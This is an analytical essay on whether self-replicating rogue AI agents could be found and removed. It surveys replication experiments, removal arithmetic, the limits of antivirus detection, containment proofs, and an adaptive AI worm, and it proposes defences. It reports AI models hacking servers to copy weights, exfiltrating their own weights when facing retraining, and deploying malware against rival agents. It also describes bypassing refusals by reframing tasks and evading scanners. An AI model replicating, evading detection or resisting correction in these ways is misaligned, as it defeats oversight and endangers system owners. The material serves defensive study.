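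Ideas can outlive the people who spread them. An American drone killed the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011, but his lectures stayed online, and the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 had some of his work on a computer. A recorded lecture does nothing until it persuades someone, who then has to learn how to make a bomb. A stored file of model weights also does nothing until someone runs it, but that person can then use the model's skills immediately.

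Efforts to remove malware can leave behind either the infections or the people responsible for them. The standard example of surviving infections is Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008. It spread to millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier for the flaw it used. In 2009 a group of companies and researchers began registering or blocking the web addresses where infected machines looked for instructions. This cut the worm off from its operators, who eventually abandoned it, but did not remove it from the infected machines.

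Six years later, researchers at Delft University of Technology estimated that nearly a million computers still had Conficker. They compared 62 countries and found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. People were removing the worm more slowly than they were replacing computers that ran Windows XP, an operating system from 2001. The researchers suspected that some internet providers had stopped trying to remove the worm because it did so little harm without operators.

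Emotet persisted in almost the opposite way. It began in 2014 as malware for stealing banking details, and its operators later sold access to the infected machines to other gangs. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over its servers. That April, German police used those servers to send the infected computers an update that deleted Emotet. Nearly all the infections were gone, but in November 2021 someone who still had the code installed a new version on computers that another gang had already infected.

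Counting infected machines would have given the wrong idea of whether Conficker or Emotet was the greater threat. Conficker was on a million machines, but nobody was controlling it and it was mostly a nuisance. Emotet had almost no infections left, but its code and some people who knew how to use it remained, and within months it was a serious threat again.

Defenders made Conficker nearly harmless by cutting the link to its operators, but a rogue AI agent carries its own ability to plan, so a copy that has lost contact with the others can still act. Someone could also rebuild the AI after a clean-up with only one stored set of weights, the software that lets the model act, and suitable hardware. An operation like the one against Emotet could therefore delete every running copy and still miss the file used to start new ones.

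### Can a model make its own copies?

Emotet's operators rebuilt it themselves. An AI could recover without such people only if it could set up working copies on its own. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tests that Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, divided this task into four parts: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, starting copies on new hardware, and staying there. Leading models of the time passed many of the tests but struggled with cloud companies' identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts, thought models could gain the full ability within a few generations.

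In another 2025 study, Pan and colleagues gave a fairly small open-weight model access to a second machine, and the model set up a working copy of itself there in 70% of attempts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares these two studies and rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. The studies conflict less than that rating suggests, because Pan and colleagues had removed the hardest step, getting into the second machine.

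The Californian group Palisade Research restored that step in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The group told agents to break into a deliberately weakened server and set up a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, which their developers keep private, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its weights consist of 122 billion numbers, called parameters.

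| Model | Weights it copied | Runs in which it refused | Success in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 14% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 10% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 56% | 33% |
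| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 62% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 19% | 33% |

Most of these rates are rough because they rest on only 25 to 50 runs. For instance, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B, measured at 33%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. But the jump from 6% to 81% in nine months is far too large to be due to chance. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

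Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. The model set up a copy in the United States, which set up one in Finland, which set up one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended it. This shows that a chain is possible but does not show that it is reliable. At a success rate of one in three per step, three steps in a row would work about once in 27 attempts. In other runs, two of the larger Qwen models had to start the next agent themselves, and 3 of 48 runs succeeded.

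The test was easy in several ways. The researchers had planted one simple weakness in each server and left out the defences a company would normally have. They named the target, so the agent didn't have to search for one, and every target had chips that could run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, poorly defended servers with such chips, which they didn't test. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a company with even moderate monitoring to fare much better.

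In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic studied household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes as possible hosts. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed for replication, but made mistakes when doing them all in a row. GLM-5.2, a more capable open-weight model from China, could complete the whole sequence. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the experiments, adds that GLM-5.2 put a small model on all eight machines of an isolated network in four runs out of five, and on seven in the other. These tests were also simplified; according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, the researchers had removed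 some of the security steps.

Several models can make copies of themselves under favourable conditions. Nobody has yet shown an AI keeping a population of copies running for weeks while people try to remove them, which persistence would require.

### Ability and inclination

The agents in these experiments copied models because researchers told them to, so the experiments don't show whether a model would do it on its own initiative. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on the institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but there was no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The institute adds that the abilities improved only in controlled, simplified environments.

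Researchers can provoke self-replication, though. Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of machines and their work came under pressure. In another study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that described plans to retrain it to obey harmful requests. Given an opportunity to copy out its own weights, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test in which Anthropic gave three Claude agents the same piece of software and told each to convert it into a different programming language. The agents didn't spread their own weights, but they ended up deploying self-replicating malware against one another, although nobody had threatened them with replacement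 or asked them to attack anything.

This last case suggests that an agent can copy itself or stop a rival process without wanting to survive, if doing so makes its task easier. Similarly, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for information about a scorer and had no initial interest in the company.

A person can also prompt a model to replicate with a single sentence. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 requests in the first stage of the Palisade tests, often on the grounds that it had no authority to enter the server. The researchers could get around such refusals by presenting the job as a hacking contest or a safety test, and anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse. So the absence of spontaneous replication in an open-weight model protects people only from accidents. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes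 an expert who considers human attackers with such tools a more immediate worry than AI systems roaming the internet.

A model's inclination matters much more when only its developer holds the weights, because an outsider can't start a copy without stealing them. It is odd, then, that these developers have relaxed their rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy no longer lists autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a category that doesn't delay a release.

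### The arithmetic of removal

Suppose 1,000 copies of a rogue AI are running, and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one. They will miss ten on average. If each search succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance that they find all 1,000 is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of finding every copy, they would need to be 99.93% sure of finding each one. For a 99% chance, they could afford to miss only one copy in 100,000.

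In theory, repeating the search helps a great deal. If a second search also has a 99% chance of finding each remaining copy, the chance of finding them all rises to about 90%. A third such search would raise it to 99.9%.

These sums assume that the copies sit still. A standard model from biology, the birth–death process, allows for growth. Each copy makes a new one at an average rate λ, and defenders remove each copy at an average rate μ. Let *q* be the chance that a single copy and all its descendants eventually die out. The next thing to happen to that copy is either removal, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or copying, with probability λ/(λ + μ). After copying there are two families, and both have to die out. Therefore

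q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] · q²

This equation has two solutions, *q* = 1 and *q* = μ/λ, and the smaller one is the right one. If copying is faster than removal, a single copy's family dies out with probability μ/λ, and *n* families all die out with probability

(μ/λ)ⁿ

If λ = 0.2 a day and μ = 0.1 a day, then on average each copy makes a new one every five days and lasts ten days before someone removes it. A single copy and its descendants have an even chance of eventually dying out. With ten copies to start, the chance that all their lines die out is about 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰), and if they don't, the number of copies doubles roughly every week. This is in line with Zhou and Freeman's guess that a replicator on household devices would double within days.

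If μ is larger than λ, the copies always die out eventually, however many there were at the start. If μ rises to 0.25, defenders remove about 22% of the copies each day. Starting from 1,000 copies, the average number falls to one after about 138 days, with roughly an 80% chance that none is left by then. Removing 22% a day is a much easier target than finding 99.93% of the copies at once. Defenders who can't find every copy at once may still eliminate them all if they keep removing copies faster than new ones appear.

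### What the arithmetic leaves out

The searches are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the same habit gives away all 1,000 copies, and investigators have a 99% chance of discovering it. Ten copies still survive on average, because there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. But the chance of finding every copy is 99%, compared with 1 in 23,000 if the searches were independent. Copies of one model tend to share habits, which helps the defenders.

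Suppose instead that 990 copies are careless and ten are careful, so every search finds the 990 and misses the ten. The success rate is again 99%, but the chance of removing every copy is zero, however many times the search is repeated. Something like this happened with Conficker. After years of effort, the machines still infected belonged mostly to people whom no clean-up campaign had reached. OpenAI had a small version of the problem in July 2026, when its staff found another checkpoint, or saved version, of the research model days after they thought they had shut down every job using it.

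The evidence on how alike AI copies would look is mixed. O'Reilly thinks their size would make them easy to detect, since each new host would require sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers and unusual chip use are visible, but they found that copies of the same model moved the weights in different ways and set themselves up differently each time. They also point out that companies that work with AI move files of this size every day. Both views can be right, because an accountancy firm would probably notice such a transfer, while a firm that rents out AI servers might not.

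The number of hosts is also limited. If copying slows as suitable machines fill up, the population levels off instead of growing for ever. With λ = 0.2 and μ = 0.1 again, it settles at about half of the machines available. Chance will eventually wipe out any such population, but how long that takes depends heavily on the number of machines. A group of ten copies lasts a little under two years on average if there is room for 20, and more than a million years if there is room for 100. A shortage of hosts therefore does more to limit the damage than to eliminate the copies, unless hosts are very scarce.

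The rates wouldn't stay constant either. In the Palisade tests a new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, so λ could briefly reach 24 or more a day if suitable targets were easy to find. Air and colleagues quote a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. Ordinary clean-up couldn't keep up with copying that fast, so defenders would have to close the weakness the copies were using. Administrators slow ordinary worms the same way, since one fix protects every machine that installs it.

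An AI might get round the fix. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, for example, have built a worm for research in which AI agents devise a new attack for each target. Copies might also get better at copying. In Anthropic's experiments, according to the Chinese report, letting each generation pass on notes about the problems it had solved raised the success rate of installation from 45% to as much as 84%. Defenders learn too, but they often put in less effort once the emergency seems to be over. With Conficker, μ dropped because the worm had become harmless, and it could also drop if an AI stayed quiet for a while.

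### What wears copies down, and what preserves them

Time works against a running copy in one respect. Its weights don't improve by themselves, while developers keep releasing better models that defenders can use to search for it. The flaws it knows how to exploit also get fixed. A copy that could evade defenders when it escaped might be easy to catch three years later.

An agent can avoid this ageing by switching models. Claude Opus 4.6 had no trouble installing Qwen's weights instead of its own, and in some runs agents worked out that the weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face unprompted. A rogue agent could do the same with a newer model and pass on its goals and notes. The old weights would disappear, but a more capable model would pursue the same goals. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario about escaped AIs, copies of a stronger model quickly replace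 most of the rogue population in this way once that model becomes widely available, and they do more harm than the copies they replace.

Small machines are plentiful but very weak hosts. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes that cost $55 each. According to 华尔街见闻, it produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a short word or part of one. At that speed, a page of text takes about half an hour, and a job that needs a million tokens takes a month. A botnet called Kimwolf once controlled about two million devices, mostly of this kind. Two million such boxes could run 133,000 copies of the model, but together they would do only about as much work as 40 high-end chips, which fit into five ordinary AI servers. An AI that hides this way would be very hard to remove but quite weak. A more capable model needs larger machines.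 There are fewer of these, and their owners are more likely to look after them.

Stored copies face none of these pressures. A file on a disk makes no network traffic, uses no chips and takes no actions that could expose it. In the birth–death model, its removal rate is zero unless someone looks for it. Stored physical samples can also go unnoticed. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and officially only two laboratories kept the virus. In 2014 a scientist clearing out a storeroom near Washington found vials of it from the 1950s that nobody had known were there, and some of the virus was still alive.

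A forgotten file can't start itself, however, and it may never matter if no person runs it and no other agent finds it. If the developer has kept the model's weights secret, there may be few such files, and the developer knows where to begin looking.

A company can't recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers who applied access to the weights of its LLaMA models. Within about a week someone had put the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's requests to take them down had little effect. A company that publishes weights deliberately is in the same position from the first day, even if it later stops offering the file.

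A student's downloaded copy of Qwen isn't a rogue AI, because it contains only the weights. The copies that Air and colleagues' agents installed also included the software for acting and the original instruction to replicate. So for an open-weight model, eradication can only mean removing the agents that are pursuing the harmful goal, along with their notes and instructions. The weights would still be available, and anyone with a reason to restart the agent could do so. Defenders would therefore need to keep searching indefinitely, as they do with malware whose code is public.

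### Is one surviving copy tolerable?

Nobody has eradicated terrorism or malware, and most people live safely enough with both. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants people to make their systems harder for replicating AIs to infect and to prepare for a world where such AIs "are here to stay". This is a policy of suppression rather than eradication, and there is a good case for it.

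A rogue AI that must hide can't use much computing power, because more activity produces more traffic, payments and complaints, which make it easier to find. Its opponents have most of the world's chips and can run better models openly. Defenders can also prioritize among copies. In *Rogue Replication Timeline*, governments can't remove all the copies without shutting down most datacentres, so they go after the most harmful ones first. By November 2026 in the story, about 100,000 copies are running. Most earn money, and only 3% are trying to cause destruction, partly because destructive copies attract the most pursuit. The story's dates were too early and its percentages are guesses, but targeting the most harmful copies first is reasonable and would tend to leave behind those that do little damage.

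Those quiet survivors are the first argument for the other answer. A copy that does no damage may be harmless, like an abandoned Conficker infection, or it may be waiting, and investigators who can't find it can't tell which. Al-Qaeda in Iraq looked nearly beaten in 2010 and needed four years to recover because it had to free, recruit and train people. An AI with access to suitable machines could recover in weeks. In the birth–death example, a single surviving copy has a 50% chance of founding a lasting population.

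Suppression also works best when harm depends on numbers. Halving the number of infected computers roughly halves the spam they send. But if one copy could do something catastrophic on its own, such as helping to create an engineered disease, reducing the population from 1,000 to ten would lower the risk without making it acceptable. Let *c* be the chance that a given surviving copy causes a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe from *N* copies over *T* years is

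1 − (1 − c)ᴺᵀ

With ten copies over fifty years and *c* at one in a million, the result is 0.05%, which is lower than the risk from many existing dangers. With *c* at one in 10,000, the result is almost 5%, a risk few people would accept if they had a choice.

We can't estimate *c* from malware, because no surviving infection has been able to plan. A very low figure seems reasonable for a model that runs on television boxes and writes a page every half hour, and hunting down its last copy probably wouldn't be worth the effort. A low figure is harder to justify for a model much cleverer than its pursuers, because it might persuade people to help it or find a use for a few hidden servers that nobody had thought of. People who expect the defenders to have equally clever AIs are less worried. But a government might well react to an escape by switching off its own most capable AIs until it understood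 what had gone wrong, and it would then have to search for the last copy without them.

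## What antivirus can and cannot do

Finding the last copies of a rogue AI would require checking a great many machines for them. Antivirus software has done this job for malware since the 1980s. It stops most attacks on most computers, but it has never caught everything, and a mathematical proof shows that it never will. Its everyday limits have little to do with that proof, and they are a better guide to how a search for AI copies would go, although some computer scientists have extended the proof to AI and concluded that nobody could contain a very intelligent system.

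### How a scanner recognises malware

The oldest method is to look for a signature, a fixed pattern that appears in a known piece of malware. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Fred Cohen, 1984) gives a toy example in which every infected file starts with the line 1234567, so a scanner can refuse to run any file that starts that way. An attacker who knows this can change the line to 123456, and the virus goes undetected until someone updates the scanner. A common signature today is a hash, a short code calculated from a whole file. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single character produces a different one.

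Malware writers exploit this weakness on a large scale. NIST, the American standards agency, warned in its *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (2013) that ready-made kits let unskilled criminals customise malware for each victim, and that scanners relying mainly on signatures can't keep up. Antivirus companies therefore combine signatures with other methods. Microsoft's current product includes:

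- rules of thumb, which flag files that share suspicious features with known malware;
- trained models that estimate how likely a file is to be malicious, some of them within milliseconds;
- sandboxing, which means running a suspicious file in isolation to see what it does;
- behaviour monitoring, which can stop a program that is already running if it starts, say, encrypting every document on the computer.

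The update system matters as much as any of these. When a customer's scanner can't classify a file, it can send the file to Microsoft, and the verdict then protects every other customer. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) follows one case minute by minute. At 11:17 on 24 October 2017, someone in St Petersburg downloaded Bad Rabbit, a new piece of ransomware (malware that locks people's files and demands payment) disguised as an update for the Flash video player. Microsoft's models estimated an 81.6% chance that the file was malicious. The system let it run because, to avoid stopping legitimate programs, it blocked only files that scored 90% or higher.

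Meanwhile, Microsoft's computers ran the file in a sandbox, recorded the changes it made and raised the estimate to 90.7%. At 11:31 a customer in Ukraine downloaded the same file, and this time the scanner blocked it. Nine customers had become victims in those 14 minutes. From then on, any scanner that checked with Microsoft could block the file by its hash alone.

### What the method depends on

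Microsoft could protect the tenth customer because it had a sample from the first. An AI agent may never leave a sample, because it can attack a machine from somewhere else. The victim then finds commands and small scripts but no model. Hugging Face recorded thousands of its intruders' actions in July 2026, but the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. Such records can help other victims recognise the same agent's habits, but they don't show what to look for on the machine where the agent is running.

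Antivirus also needs the owner's cooperation. According to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*, the fastest protection works only if the owner turns on online checks, lets the scanner send samples automatically and keeps it up to date. Most owners agree to this because malware threatens them. But a government knowingly sheltering a rogue AI would not install a scanner that looks for it, and neither would an agent that rented a server under a false name.

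Finally, the scanner must have more control over the machine than the malware has. Malware with administrator rights can switch the scanner off or install a rootkit, a set of files that changes how the operating system works to hide the infection. NIST therefore recommends preventing users from disabling their antivirus and giving accounts only the rights they need. Owners often have to reinstall everything to remove the stealthiest infections.

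Cloud companies are in a better position than most owners. A customer's system usually runs inside a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, and the company controls the hypervisor, the program that runs it. An agent with full control of the virtual machine still can't alter the hypervisor unless it finds a flaw in it. However, some companies also sell virtual machines with encrypted memory that even the company can't read, and an agent could rent one.

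Giving a scanner this much control is also risky. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because its software ran at the deepest level of the operating system. Fast updates add to the risk, since a system that distributes one company's discovery within minutes can distribute its mistakes as quickly.

### Why no detector can be perfect

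Suppose a company sells a perfect virus detector, D. Given any program, D always finishes, labels the program either "virus" or "harmless", and is never wrong. Cohen showed that D can't exist by describing a program that turns the detector against itself. Call it P:

1. P runs D on P's own code.
2. If D labels P a virus, P stops without doing anything else.
3. If D labels P harmless, P infects another program.

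If D labels P a virus, P never spreads, so it isn't a virus and D has raised a false alarm. If D labels P harmless, P spreads and D has missed a virus. D is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is never wrong. The argument doesn't depend on how D works, so a more sophisticated detector would fail too. P can examine itself because a program is also a file, and it can read that file like any other.

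*Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, mentions a small gap in this argument that Franz Steinparz noticed in 1991. If D is itself a virus, then P spreads an infection merely by running D, so D can correctly label P a virus. A later proof by Cohen uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will ever stop, for any program and any input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve this problem. Cohen proved that a perfect virus detector could be used to solve it, so no such detector can exist.

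A scanner that watches what programs do, instead of reading their code, faces the same problem. Cohen's example was a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into a form a computer can run. A compiler that produces a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, though this is a legitimate use. Whether it also spreads something harmful depends on the code it is given, so the scanner still has to judge code.

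Cohen still thought that a suitable scanner could detect any particular virus. "No infection can exist that cannot be detected," he wrote. Chess and White (2000), in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*, showed that this is false if detection must be error-free. Each copy of their imaginary virus contains a replaceable program, which it runs on itself. If the result is "virus", the copy stops. Otherwise it spreads, and replaces that program with a random one in the new copy. For any detector, some possible copy contains that detector, and the detector will be wrong about that copy for the reason Cohen gave. Even an analyst who has a sample and understands it completely can't write an error-free scanner for this virus.

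The two results look alike but differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". With *A* for a detector and *V* for a virus, they are:

- Cohen: ∀*A* ∃*V*: *A* does not detect *V* without error
- Chess and White: ∃*V* ∀*A*: *A* does not detect *V* without error

Cohen showed that any virus detector that never raises false alarms will miss some virus. Chess and White went further and showed that there is a single virus that no such detector can catch in all its forms.

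Chess and White expected little practical effect. The copies that would cause false alarms almost spread but don't, and no customer would complain if a scanner blocked one. They thought the main use of Cohen's theorem was to let experts dismiss, without further study, any product claimed to catch all viruses, known and unknown.

Something like Cohen's program does exist, however. Malware writers can buy the same scanners as everyone else, test new malware on them and release only what gets through. An AI agent could do this too. The defence is to keep part of the detector where the attacker can't run it freely, which is one advantage of having the antivirus company make the final check on its own servers.

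### What the theorems leave open

The theorems rule out a detector that always gives an answer, is never wrong and works on every possible program. Designers can build a useful detector if they give up one of these requirements.

Antivirus designers usually give up some accuracy. Blocking every program would stop all viruses and blocking none would avoid all false alarms, so designers look for a useful compromise. They can also let the scanner leave some cases undecided. Selçuk and colleagues describe a research tool that compares a program's logic with templates of malicious behaviour and returns only "yes" or "don't know". It recognised all fourteen of the Netsky and Bagle email worms that its developers tried, because rewording the code didn't change the logic. It missed the Sober worms because of a limitation in the prototype, not because of Cohen's theorem.

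The theorems also assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine with *M* bits of memory has a finite number of possible states, 2ᴹ, so in principle a detector could check them all if it had enough time. But for one million bits, a tiny amount by today's standards, that number has more than 300,000 digits. Diomidis Spinellis proved in 2003 that detecting viruses up to a fixed length is possible but "NP-complete", a label for problems whose hardest cases computer scientists expect to take impractically long.

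A third option is to block every program that isn't on the owner's approved list, without judging whether it is harmful. NIST recommends this for organisations with high security needs, although it also blocks harmless programs that nobody has approved. Microsoft noted that Bad Rabbit couldn't run on a version of Windows that accepted only programs from Microsoft's store.

A datacentre could do the same with AI models by running only weights files whose hashes are on a list. An agent couldn't then install an unapproved model there unless it could alter the list. The rule would suit a hospital that uses two or three models, but not a company that develops models and produces new weights files all day. It also wouldn't stop an agent elsewhere from doing harm through approved programs, such as committing fraud with a web browser and an email account.

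### Does the proof apply to AI?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any person. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Their proof goes like this:

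1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops.
4. The checker could therefore be used to find out whether any program stops on any input, and Turing proved that this is impossible.

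This shows only that no checker works for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the result to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Predicting whether it will do harm would then be as hard as the general problem.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University objected to this step in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, the response argues, developers only need to decide whether their own program is safe, not whether every possible program is. They can write it so that its behaviour is easy to check, and they can design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

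Alfonseca and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They thought methods for proving software correct work only on very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that an AI able to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted. Today's AI agents give this view some support, since much of what they do is write and run new code. But being able to run any program doesn't make a system unpredictable in principle. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, and we can still predict a good deal of what people do. A time limit also removes the halting problem, because a checker can run a program for an hour to see whether it stops in that time.

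In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem but conclude that developers should build AI out of parts with proven properties. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, because it is a fixed amount of arithmetic. A second program, which they call a judge, can then inspect the output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless default, however bad the network is. An agent, which runs the network repeatedly, might never finish, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop.

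This guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, as they acknowledge, and nobody knows how to write a program that recognises harm in general. A judge that inspects one output at a time might also approve a hundred steps that look innocent but do damage together. The difficulty of recognising harm comes from not being able to define it precisely, and would remain even if Turing's theorem were false.

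The theorem also depends on the second half of the definition, that the control strategy must let the machine act whenever it would do no harm. Without that half, people could contain the machine by keeping it switched off or disconnected from everything, without having to predict what it would do. Alfonseca and colleagues object that this would sacrifice the benefits of the AI, which is a good objection but not a mathematical one. They proved that no automatic checker can block every harmful action while permitting every harmless one. In the abstract of the journal version, they more cautiously call "total containment" impossible. They also point out that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and that computability theory can't be used to determine whether a superintelligence would be safe enough in practice.

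### The false-alarm problem

A more practical limit comes from the rarity of infections. Suppose there are 100 million servers in the world and 1,000 of them have a copy of a rogue AI. A scanner catches 99% of the infected servers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. These are the results:

| | Infected | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 990 | 99,999 | 100,989 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,011 |
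| All servers | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 100,000,000 |

The scanner raises about 101,000 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them are real. In general, if *p* is the share of machines with an infection, *s* the share of infections that the scanner catches and *f* the share of clean machines that it wrongly flags, the chance that an alarm is real is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*. Even if a scanner caught every infected server, 99% of its alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be real, its designers would have to reduce *f* from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

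Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, assumed that a small office network produces a million log entries a day, twenty of them from break-ins. Even with perfect detection, one false alarm per 100,000 harmless entries would make only about two-thirds of the alarms real. At one per 1,000, about 2% would be real, and he expected that the person in charge would already have stopped checking the alarms.

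How much this matters depends on what people do with an alarm. If checking a flagged server takes an hour, 101,000 alarms are about a year's work for fifty people, or a week's work for 2,500. That is a small effort for finding 990 copies of a dangerous AI, provided the copies stay where they are. But if the scanner switched off every flagged server automatically, it would cut off about 100,000 servers that don't hold a copy, and some of those might run hospitals or payment systems. Repeating the scan daily could also produce new false alarms each day.

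Investigators can reduce false alarms with a second test. If it has the same error rates as the first scanner and its mistakes are unrelated to the first scanner's, about 980 infected and 100 clean servers will fail both tests, and 91% of those alarms will be real. But the mistakes may well be related. A small company that runs an unusual AI agent at odd hours might fail both tests for the same innocent reason.

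Searching fewer machines also helps, though defenders can't narrow the search this way for an ordinary virus. If only a million of the servers have chips that can run the model, scanning just those would produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of 100,000, and half of all alarms would be real. But the clean servers in this group are the ones that most resemble an infected server, because many of them run AI models. If the scanner wrongly flagged 2% of them, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real. The narrower scan would also miss any copy stored on the other 99 million servers.

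### What a signature for an AI could be

A hash of the weights file would identify an exact copy of a model, but a slight change to any one of the file's billions of numbers would produce a different hash without noticeably affecting what the model does. Cohen foresaw viruses that disguise themselves by adding random, useless statements to each new copy, and weights are even easier to alter without affecting how they work.

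A scanner could instead measure how similar two sets of weights are. This might catch many altered copies, because a lightly retrained model usually keeps most of its weights close to their original values. An agent could evade this check by encrypting the stored file or switching to another model. For an open-weight model, even a perfect match would prove very little, because many people have the same file for legitimate reasons. A scanner could look for the rogue copy's notes and instructions instead, but an agent can reword those in seconds.

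That leaves detecting a rogue copy by its behaviour. Heavy chip use and large transfers wouldn't set it apart at a company that works with AI. Logging in to strangers' machines is more telling and would give away an agent that was spreading. But this sign would miss an agent that was earning money by writing code, and a server's owner might see nothing wrong with that work.

Signatures can be useful once investigators have caught a rogue copy that doesn't change much. In other cases, they would have to combine weak clues, and the fewer rogue copies there are, the larger the share of alarms that will be false.

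### A worm that doesn't depend on one flaw

Defenders can stop an ordinary worm by fixing the flaw it uses, even without a good scanner. Computers with Microsoft's patch were safe from WannaCry in 2017. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto argued that this remedy is no longer enough against a worm that works out a new attack for each target. They built such a worm around an unaltered open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single high-end chip.

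The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, a mix of Windows, Linux and household-type devices, and let it run for seven days each time without intervening. On average, it gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most of the failures happened because the model made mistakes in its code. But different copies kept trying the same machine until one got in.

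The group also set up machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model had been trained. When given published information about these flaws, the worm broke in on 41 of 67 attempts. An ordinary worm could not have used them unless its author had built in a way to do so. Owners who take months to install a patch would be in much greater danger from this worm.

The experiment only partly supports the claim about patching. The worm exploited many kinds of weaknesses, from old software flaws to default passwords, so fixing one flaw everywhere would have protected some machines and left many others exposed. But a machine with no flaw the model could exploit would still have been safe, and the researchers had planted at least one in every machine. None of the machines had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Real company networks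 are often poorly maintained, but few are that open.

Guan and colleagues also gave the worm special tools for copying itself, which it used successfully on 88% of the machines it had taken over. In the main runs, the worm's copies shared a pool of chips, so those runs didn't test whether it could set up the model on captured hardware. In a separate test, it did so in 69% of 32 attempts.

The worm was slow because the model had to run hundreds of calculations for each target. It took about five days to reach half of the network, while WannaCry spread to hundreds of thousands of computers within days. The worm also did not hide its activity, and it left regular traces that a monitoring system could learn to recognise. Guan and colleagues warn that neither of these advantages for defenders will last, because models are getting faster and an attacker could instruct the worm to hide its traces.

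Their proposed defences mostly involve giving such a worm less to work with:

- organisations can use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems first, and test and install patches faster;
- they can divide a network into small sections, so that one captured machine can reach only a few others;
- they can require a fresh check of identity for every request, even from inside the network;
- they can remove software that a machine doesn't need.

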